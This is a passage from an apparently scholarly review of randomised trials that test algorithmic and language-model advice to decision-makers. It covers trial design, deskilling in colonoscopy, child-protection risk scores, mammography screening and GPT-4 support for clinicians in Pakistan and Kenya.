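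In period 3, Ana and Hugo have always had advice, while Ben and Eve have never had it. Dev sees it for the first time, and Gita has just lost it. The estimates for that period are therefore

global: average of Ana and Hugo − average of Ben and Eve

immediate: Dev − average of Ben and Eve

habituation: average of Ana and Hugo − Dev

skilling: Gita − average of Ben and Eve

The comparisons are between people in the same period, so a change in the caseload affects both sides equally. Cara and Finn do not contribute to these four estimates in period 3.

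A real trial would assign several people to most of these schedules. Wang and Baiocchi derive the allocation that minimises the worst-case combined error in the four effects. For 20 people and five periods, their formula assigns about three people to never receive advice, two or three to always receive it, two to each starting time and one or two to each stopping time.

The design assumes that decision-makers do not influence one another and that the algorithm stays the same throughout. The second assumption excludes language models that adapt to their users.

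### Choosing between the designs

Randomising cases gives a biased estimate of the global effect if advice in earlier cases affects later decisions. Wang and Baiocchi calculate this bias for three simple patterns of behaviour. In the first, people develop automation bias, a growing tendency to accept whatever the algorithm recommends. In the second, they develop alert fatigue and follow the advice less after each mistake they see. In the third, they become better calibrated, learning when to follow the advice and when to reject it.

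Let p be the share of cases with advice, μ the share of recommendations that are correct, and β the strength of the influence of past cases. The table gives the bias in a long trial, first as a formula and then with p = 0.5, μ = 0.75 and β = 0.2:

| Behaviour | Bias in the share of correct decisions | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | −5 |
| Alert fatigue | +(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | +1.25 |
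| Better calibration | −(1 − p)β | −10 |

A negative figure means that the trial makes the advice look less useful than it would be under full use. Automation bias produces a negative figure in this model because people know nothing that the algorithm does not, so following a good algorithm more often always helps. If people do have knowledge of their own, growing automation bias could make their decisions worse, and a half-and-half trial would then make the advice look too good.

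The staggered design removes the bias but makes the estimate much less precise. With five periods and the allocation above, only 27 per cent of the participants contribute to the estimate of the global effect in the last period. The trial therefore needs almost four times as many participants to estimate that effect as precisely as a trial that gives half of its participants advice throughout and the other half none.

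Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to find how many decision-makers the staggered design needs before its total error, from bias and chance together, is smaller than that of randomising cases:

| Behaviour | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 175 | 833 | 3,678 |
| Alert fatigue | 5,827 | Never, in the range tried | Never, in the range tried |
| Better calibration | Any number tried | 260 | 1,247 |

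Most trials are much smaller. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers, and Dane County had essentially one. The choice of design therefore depends on how many people are available and what the researchers want to learn:

| | Randomise cases | Randomise decision-makers | Stagger starts and stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global effect | Biased if past advice matters | Unbiased if colleagues don't influence each other | Unbiased under the same condition |
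| Precision | Usually highest | Lower, because people differ | Usually lowest |
| People needed | One is enough | Many | At least two per period, often hundreds |
| Separates the four effects | No | No | Yes |

Randomising decision-makers is the best default for a tool that a whole hospital system will use for years, because it estimates the global effect without using participants to estimate the other three effects. A court with one or two judges can only randomise cases, and it should present the result as the effect of advice that judges see in half of their cases.

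A court with several judges has a simpler option than the staggered design. It can randomise which cases come with advice but vary the share between judges, for example 25 per cent for some and 75 per cent for others. In the worked example of exposure, these two groups would follow conflicting advice with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and a straight line through those points gives the correct 0.7 for full use. This projection assumes that the relationship is a straight line, which the court could test by adding a third group of judges who receive advice in every case. Economists use similar designs to study job programmes, where helping one person can affect another's chances.

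### Do people lose skill when they use advice?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

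The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, stayed the same at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

The reported fall comes from a non-randomised comparison of two periods, although the centres were taking part in a randomised trial that switched the AI on or off by date. It has the same weakness as comparing a court before and after it adopts a risk score. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but the reason for the examination was missing in 37 per cent of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical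 reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as further possible explanations.

If using the AI did cause the fall, it would also lower the unassisted rate in trials where the same doctors work with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI had lowered those doctors' unassisted rate by 6 points, their rate with AI would have been only about 2 points above their original rate.

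A later study found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. This order was the same for everyone, so the study was not randomised either. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

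| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

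The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish situation is the relevant one for trials that randomise cases, because decision-makers in these trials also switch between working with and without advice.

Other observational studies suggest that doctors learn from working with AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. However, ordinary experience over the three years could have masked some loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*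 (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better independently than those who had not, but the study included only six doctors.

A randomised study could answer the question by giving AI to some doctors, withdrawing it and then comparing them with doctors who had never used it. Detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 815 colonoscopies per group if their results were independent. If each doctor did 100, and differences between doctors accounted for 2 per cent of the variation, the study would need about 25 doctors per group. It would need more if the doctors differed as much as the Norwegian doctors, whose detection rates ranged from 12 to 46 per cent at the start.

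## What have trials in child protection and other public agencies found?

Child protection agencies face a decision much like the one at a bail hearing. When someone phones to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, officials have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. The child may come to harm if they don't, but an investigation may distress a family that has done nothing wrong. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) puts the number of such calls in the United States at about four million a year, far more than agencies can investigate.

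At least three randomised trials have tested risk scores in this setting. They involved more decision-makers than the Dane County trial, and one measured outcomes using records kept outside the agency.

### A score for calls about children

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. On weekday mornings, teams of about six social workers reviewed new reports, called referrals, and decided which to investigate. About 170 workers took part, and they chose to investigate roughly 30 per cent of referrals.

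The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. That risk was below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use what the caller had just said. Its AUC was 0.76, higher than the PSA's. The teams could already look up nearly all the records behind the score, so the score mostly saved them the work of summarising a long history.

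The researchers randomly assigned each household, by mother, to a group in which the team either saw the score or did not. Children stayed in their mother's group if someone reported them again, which matters because the average child in the trial had more than two referrals. The analysis covers 4,681 children from 2,832 referrals. The teams did not have to use the score, but when it was available they wrote it in their notes for 73 per cent of the children, so they consulted it at least that often.

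The same workers decided cases with and without scores, so seeing scores in some cases could have affected their decisions in others (interference). Grimon and Mills found no sign that control cases turned out differently on days when more of the other families had scores. Like the daily test in Dane County, this check would miss a gradual change in workers' habits.

### Why the outcome came from hospital records

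An agency's own records are a poor measure of harm because its decisions affect what the records contain. Bruises that an investigator may find on a home visit go unrecorded if nobody visits. Advice that led teams to look into more of the cases where children were being abused would raise the number of confirmed cases even if it made those children safer. Foster care placements are just as ambiguous, since a placement is both a sign of danger and the agency's remedy for it.

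Grimon and Mills therefore matched the children to hospital records from the whole state, since a hospital records a broken arm whether or not the agency investigated the family. They combined six counts into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits (such as an asthma attack that earlier treatment would have prevented), exposure to harmful substances, diagnosed maltreatment, and injuries from assault or self-harm. They left out the first 30 days after the referral because an investigation may itself send a child to a doctor in that period.

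Hospital records measure harm in the same way for every child, but they do not remove the selective labels problem, and they omit harm that no doctor sees. American doctors must report suspected abuse, so frightened parents might avoid hospitals, and admissions could fall without any child being safer. This is unlikely to explain the results, because the total number of hospital visits hardly changed and families whom the agency does not investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

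### From 29 per cent to 21

In the January 2025 draft, children whose teams could see the score had 29 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, a fall of 0.06 visits per child from 0.21. In the February 2026 version, the reduction is 21 per cent. The earlier figure covers only the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year, for whom the researchers had at least eight months of hospital records. They had not specified this subset in their registered plan. The later figure covers all 4,681 children.

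The new estimate follows the plan more closely but is less certain (p = 0.068), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 44 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had not registered a way of combining the hospital outcomes either, but four alternatives gave similar results, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

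A few dozen children account for much of the effect. Grimon and Mills report that access to the score prevented two-thirds of the cases in the worst 1 per cent of the harm index. That 1 per cent is about 47 children, which implies roughly 33 in the control group and 14 in the treatment group. They estimate that preventing about 20 cases of maltreatment would save the public $1.25 million, while the tool cost $280,000 to build and run for two years. They acknowledge that some of those children had probably already suffered maltreatment, which would make the saving smaller.

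The randomisation also had two problems. A software error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. After the error was fixed, siblings with no mother on record were randomised separately, and if any of them was assigned to the score group, the whole family was. Three siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. Adjusting for the number of siblings corrects this, because assignment was still random among families of the same size.

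These problems and other exclusions, such as children whose siblings were already in the trial, removed about a third of the children originally randomised. An early draft reported as a main finding that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families. This pattern disappeared when Grimon and Mills dropped 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool. Dropping them is reasonable because the score could not have affected decisions in their cases, but the change shows how easily chance can produce a striking pattern in a trial of this size.

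### Better choices without following the score

Teams with the score investigated about the same share of children as teams without it, and they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. By the usual measures of reliance, the advice had no influence, but Grimon and Mills argue that it changed which children the teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores.

Their main evidence comes from the children the teams decided not to investigate. Harm among them was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score (standard error 0.033). Since the agency did little for these children, the difference suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. In the homes they visited, investigators found existing injuries on 11 per cent of children if the team had seen the score and on 6 per cent if it had not. The investigators did not normally see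 the score, so it should not have made them look harder.

These estimates are consistent only if investigations prevent a lot of harm. Suppose the score led teams to investigate riskier children in place of safer ones. If underlying risk fell by 0.06 among the 70 per cent of children not investigated, it must have risen by 0.06 × 70/30 = 0.14 among the 30 per cent who were. For harm to fall by 0.05 across all children, investigations must have prevented 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 more harm per investigated child than in the control group, which is more than the added risk of 0.14. That is possible if investigations help the most endangered children most, but chance has probably inflated some of the figures. The children in the score group may also have been slightly safer to begin with, although their earlier hospital visits were similar and a safer group would not explain why investigators found more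 injuries.

The teams' notes offer a clue to what changed. With the score, 63 per cent of notes mentioned siblings or custody, compared with 59 per cent without it. Words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", appeared in 69 per cent compared with 65. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score took over the chore of summarising the family's past, which left the team more attention for the new allegation. They describe this with a simple model in which a team perceives a child's true risk, r, plus some random noise, ε. If the team makes the best use of what it perceives, the variance of its remaining error is

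V(r) × V(ε) / (V(r) + V(ε))

This is 0.5 when both variances equal 1, and it falls to 0.33 if the score halves the variance of the noise. In a group where the variance of true risk is four times as large, the same score lowers it from 0.8 to 0.44, about twice the reduction.

In the model, a score can help people who do not follow it, but the model is equally consistent with other kinds of help. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have worked, just by reminding the team to think about the family's history. As in Dane County, a third group given a summary of the history but no score would have tested this.

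### Differences between groups of children

According to the 2025 abstract, access to the score reduced hospitalisations "especially for disadvantaged groups". The estimated gap in harm between Black children and others shrank by 62 per cent, and the gaps for Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food assistance shrank by between 55 and 82 per cent. None of these changes is statistically significant, and a joint test of all four gives a p-value of 0.36. Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, and race was missing for 29 per cent. The researchers had not registered a comparison by gender.

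The evidence on investigations is slightly stronger. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the score, the gap was 2 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a change this large (p = 0.03). But the result depends on splitting the scores at the median. In the registered analysis, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20, the change is smaller and not statistically significant. The change among Black children across all scores is also not significant.

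Studies without randomisation have had mixed results. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, describe one that found smaller racial disparities after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool. Another found that such tools increased investigations of poorer families in some counties and reduced disparities in others.

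### Estimating the algorithm alone

The Colorado trial had no group of cases decided by the algorithm alone, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids it for others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead calculated a best case for the algorithm, similar to the bounds used for the PSA but one-sided. They assumed that the algorithm would select the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores for investigation, then looked at the control group, where teams had decided without it.

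If the team and the algorithm agreed about a child, the researchers took the outcome from hospital records. If the team investigated a child the algorithm would not have selected, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. If the algorithm would have selected a child the team did not investigate, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation from the child's recorded harm and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

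Under these assumptions the algorithm can never do worse than the teams alone, so the exercise can't show which is better. But it can compare the algorithm with teams that had the score. Those teams did better than the algorithm's best case if an investigation lowers the harm index by less than one standard deviation, though the difference could be due to chance.

Pittsburgh's agency has used a rule that requires it to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above when it had (p = 0.07 for the difference). Such a rule might therefore have helped teams without the score, while adding little for teams that had it. Following the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children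 than the teams did.

### Do fewer referrals mean less harm?

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score along with the usual case records. The scores led the agency to place more of the highest-risk children in foster care and give them more services, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

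A fall in referrals is encouraging, but referrals count reported concerns rather than harm, and they can change for reasons other than safety. A family that receives services meets more professionals who might report it, so referrals could rise even as the child becomes safer. In that case the measured fall would understate the benefit. But a teacher who knows that the agency is already involved may see no need to call again, which would lower referrals without making the child safer.

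Foster care can also reduce the number of new referrals without making children who stay at home any safer. Suppose that 40 per cent of high-risk children who stay at home have another referral, and that children in foster care have none. If the county places 20 of 100 such children instead of 10, referrals fall from 36 to 32. The placed children may well be better off, but a count of referrals leaves out the serious harm of separating them from their parents, just as a count of new crimes leaves out the burden of detention. To decide whether the extra placements were right, the county would need a measure such as hospital admissions, and a view of how bad a needless placement is compared with a missed danger.

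The two measures can differ widely, as they did in Colorado. The share of children with another referral was 1.8 percentage points lower with the score, from a base of 61 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone with only the agency's records would have concluded that the tool made no clear difference.

### A score read after the discussion

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran an earlier trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado, with a similar tool from the same developers. They randomised the teams that met each day, so a child reported twice could be in the score group once and the control group once. This design is adequate for studying the decision but makes any later effect on the child harder to measure. The Covid-19 pandemic then weakened the trial further, and the teams moved their meetings online.

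*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that caseworkers who had the risk score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to turn away low-risk ones.

Their own study shows why the effect was small. They transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams with and without the score discussed 207 referrals. Caseworkers welcomed scores that confirmed their view and found those in the middle of the scale uninformative; one called them "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to old events. Their objections were often reasonable, since the model used no information about the current allegation. One caseworker said of the score, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think,"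 and the researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision.

The timing of the score may have mattered. In Douglas County, teams had to reach an initial view before looking at the score. In Grimon and Mills's county, someone read out the score after the allegation and before the team deliberated, so it could influence the discussion. No trial in this setting has randomised the timing, and the counties also differed in other ways.

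| | Grimon and Mills's county | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams, before deliberating | Supervisors, with the case records | Teams, after an initial view |
| Effect on decisions | Same number of investigations, apparently of children at greater risk | More placements and services at the highest scores | Slightly more investigations of high-risk cases |
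| Measure of later harm | Hospital records | New referrals to the agency | None outside the agency's records |
| Likely mechanism | Better use of other information | Acting on the score | Mostly confirmation of existing views |

It is also unclear how long such effects last. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they compared how decisions changed in the two sessions after the county introduced the tool. Morning teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk cases, but the effect faded after the early months. The comparison was not randomised, so it depends on morning and afternoon cases otherwise following the same trend. The finding of small effects is a little more credible because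 Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial.

Grimon and Mills likewise found no benefit for the last quarter of children to enter their trial. This could mean that the benefit faded over time, but those children had the shortest follow-up, and teams could see everyone's score once the trial ended.

### When the algorithm's choice takes effect

Agencies have more freedom to let an algorithm decide when organising their own work. Peru's environmental enforcement agency did so in 2023, when it had a large backlog of cases against companies. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, analysed 1,405 cases handled by 95 legal analysts.

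The experiment randomly assigned analysts to receive a list of cases either from their manager, as before, or from an algorithm. The algorithm estimated how long each case would take and how much each analyst could handle, then looked for the allocation that would complete the most work without letting too many cases expire. The experiment separately randomised which cases came with suggested dates for completing each stage. Analysts could ignore these dates.

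Analysts finished about 40 per cent of cases on time when managers assigned them, and about 5 percentage points fewer when they worked from the algorithm's lists. Suggested dates raised the on-time rate by about 4 points, mostly in cases that managers had assigned. Neither the lists nor the dates affected fines, appeals or the results of appeals, so the analysts do not seem to have traded quality for speed.

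Both effects are modest for an experiment of this size. A simple comparison between two halves of 1,405 cases has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Randomising analysts makes the comparison of lists even less precise, though adjusting for case type can recover some precision.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the result to managers having information that the algorithm lacked. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm spread the work more evenly. The agency had also hired many temporary staff for the backlog. It had not yet recruited 34 of the 104 planned analysts when the algorithm drew up its lists, so the algorithm could hardly have matched cases to their strengths.

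The trial therefore shows the loss from replacing managers with this particular algorithm. It does not show how managers would have done with the algorithm's list as advice, because no group used the list that way. The suggested dates were the closest thing to advice in the experiment, but they concerned when analysts should work on a case, not who should have it.

Ferreira and Cermeño León also describe an experiment in Senegal by Bachas and colleagues, which compared tax audits chosen by inspectors with audits chosen by a transparent risk-scoring algorithm. They cite it among studies in which giving officials less discretion can reduce performance, especially when officials have relevant knowledge that the data lack.

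In tax audits, as in child protection, a problem is found only if someone investigates. A trial that audits taxpayers chosen by the algorithm as well as those chosen by inspectors can uncover evasion among taxpayers the inspectors would not have audited, which past audit data cannot do. But the amount of evasion found also depends on how hard inspectors search, and they may search harder when they chose the taxpayer themselves. Where possible, such a trial should keep inspectors from knowing how each taxpayer was selected.

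## What have trials in medicine found?

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, of which 149 were in medicine. Many of these medical trials use process measures, which record what the clinician did, such as finding a tumour or choosing a suitable drug. Patient outcomes record what happened to the patient afterwards. The largest recent trials show how advice can improve process measures without improving patient outcomes.

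### A mammography trial that also changed the number of readers

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of another way of reading them, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, software at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms. The women did not know their group, but the 16 radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

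In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists were instructed to display these marks only after reading the image themselves. They were also told to recall the 1 per cent of women at highest risk for more tests, unless the program had obviously made a mistake. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the program.

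| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent), with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

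MASAI measured the effect of a new workflow, and the advice was only one part of it. In the AI group, radiologists received a risk score, marks on the image and an instruction about whom to recall, and about nine mammograms in ten had one reader instead of two. A test of advice alone would have kept the number of readers the same. If a single reader misses more cancers than two, the advice helped more than the overall result suggests. But radiologists may also read more carefully when they know that nobody will check their work. A third group, with two readers and the program, would have helped to separate these effects. MASAI's comparison is still the right one for a health service that wants to adopt the whole workflow.

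Two studies did not use random assignment. The AI-STREAM study in Korea, where one radiologist reads each image, was closer to a test of advice alone. It found 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI support, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about 4 per cent more. The review pools these studies with MASAI but advises against using the combined figure, because the three were designed to answer different questions.

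### More cancers found, but not clearly fewer missed

Finding a cancer earlier does not always help the patient. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a woman who has one is treated unnecessarily. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

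*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio is 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the difference could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 600,000 women per group to detect a fall of this size reliably, by the formula used earlier for Dane County.

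The trial still met its goal, which was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20 per cent, and the confidence interval excludes a rise in interval cancers of more than 18 per cent. Because the new workflow saves radiologists so much time, a health service might reasonably adopt it even if it prevents no interval cancers.

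Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found:

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which brings the known cancers to 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, and chance does not easily explain a gap of 65. With normal screening, most of the extra cancers in the AI group would probably not have been found during the follow-up period.

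The rise in sensitivity may therefore be less useful than it looks. If the program had found those 65 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to (262 + 65) / (262 + 65 + 93), or 77.9 per cent. That increase alone is more than half of the reported rise. The problem resembles selective labels in court, because the way radiologists read the images partly determines which cancers anyone learns about.

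The extra cancers may still have been worth finding. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the program did not lead to more detections of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though that difference could be due to chance. Interval cancers are themselves a substitute for the outcome that matters most, death from breast cancer, which is rarer and takes longer to observe.

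### Doctors with language models on written cases

Some trials use written cases, so they don't have to wait for patients' outcomes. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual sources or their usual sources alone. Each doctor had an hour to decide how to manage up to five cases based on real patients. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial of diagnosis. They randomised 60 doctors in Pakistan, of whom 58 finished, and gave them 75 minutes for up to six cases. The model was GPT-4o, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. In both trials, experts graded the answers against a scoring guide.

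| Average score | Doctors with usual sources | Doctors who also had the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Qazi and colleagues, diagnosis | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |

After statistical adjustment, the model raised scores by 6.5 percentage points in the first trial (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and by 27.5 in the second (22.8 to 32.2). However, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier trial on diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues, found no significant improvement.

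Doctors in Pakistan who had the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so they must have rejected or overlooked some of its good answers. Goh and colleagues' comparison with the model alone is much less certain because it uses only 25 answers from the model.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that their results underscore a "critical need for AI education", but every participant had taken the same kind of AI training, so the trial cannot show this. To test the training, researchers would have to give everyone the model and train only half of them.

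Both sets of scores also depend on what the graders chose to reward. Goh and colleagues' graders gave points for correct answers and took none away for wrong ones. In terms of classification risk, this sets the loss ratio at zero, because a doctor loses points for missing a necessary test but not for ordering a needless one. Such scoring favours long answers, which language models readily produce. Scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters, and adjusting for length reduced the estimated benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. The true benefit may lie between these figures, since some of the extra text probably contained good ideas.

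Goh and colleagues also had graders check separately whether answers could hurt a patient. The graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7 per cent of answers from doctors with GPT-4 and 7.5 per cent of answers from doctors without it. GPT-4 helped doctors mention more of the right steps, but there is no sign that it made them less likely to propose a dangerous one.

### Live care in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o at key points in a visit, such as after the officer enters a diagnosis. It then shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but can reject the advice.

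*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Independent doctors who read the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

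Treatment errors fell by 22 per cent when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the visits, compared with 13 per cent when humans graded them. The human figure is safer to rely on, because a language model may grade records more favourably when another model from the same company has helped to shape them.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, later tested nearly the same tool by randomly assigning 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it. They randomised officers instead of patients because using the tool with some patients might change how an officer treated others. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients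 on days 3 and 14, and a panel of doctors classified the events, both without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed slightly more often for patients whose officers had the tool (102 of 4,693, or 2.2 per cent) than for the others (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 per cent). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

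This can happen when officers with the tool see more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. Suppose that treatment without the tool fails for 4 per cent of patients at one clinic and 1 per cent at another, and that the tool cuts both rates by a quarter. Officers with the tool see three-quarters of their patients at the first clinic, while the other officers see only a quarter of theirs there. The overall failure rate is then 2.4 per cent with the tool and 1.75 per cent without it, although the tool helps at both clinics. The real trial had similar imbalances. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 patients and the others saw 24, while at another, officers with the tool saw 90 and the others saw 585. The adjusted estimate is therefore fairer, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures.

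That estimate amounts to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. It is imprecise mainly because Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a lot to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. They attribute the imprecision to failures being rarer than expected, but the failure rate in the control group was 2 per cent, as they had planned for.

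The paper's statement that the tool "was safe" also calls for caution. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and an independent review attributed none of these events to the tool. But with so few events, the confidence interval for the odds of death or hospital admission with the tool runs from 0.30 to 1.94 times the odds in the control group, so the trial cannot rule out that the tool nearly doubles those odds.

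### Why better records did not clearly lead to better health

The panel also graded the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better grade were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Several things could explain why such a clear gain had so little apparent effect on the patients' health.

Most mistakes in primary care do no harm within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that graders found a treatment error in about 55 of every 100 visits without the tool, yet in the later trial treatment failed for only 2 patients in 100. If errors caused all of these failures and the tool prevented 13 per cent of errors at every level of seriousness, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. A trial would need almost 70,000 patients per group to detect that difference with 80 per cent power, allowing for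 the clustering of patients by officer as Agweyu and colleagues did. The tool could reduce failures by more if it mainly prevents the most serious errors, which is what the red alerts are for.

But officers often did not act fully on those alerts. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and judged the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. Officers followed it completely in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28 per cent.

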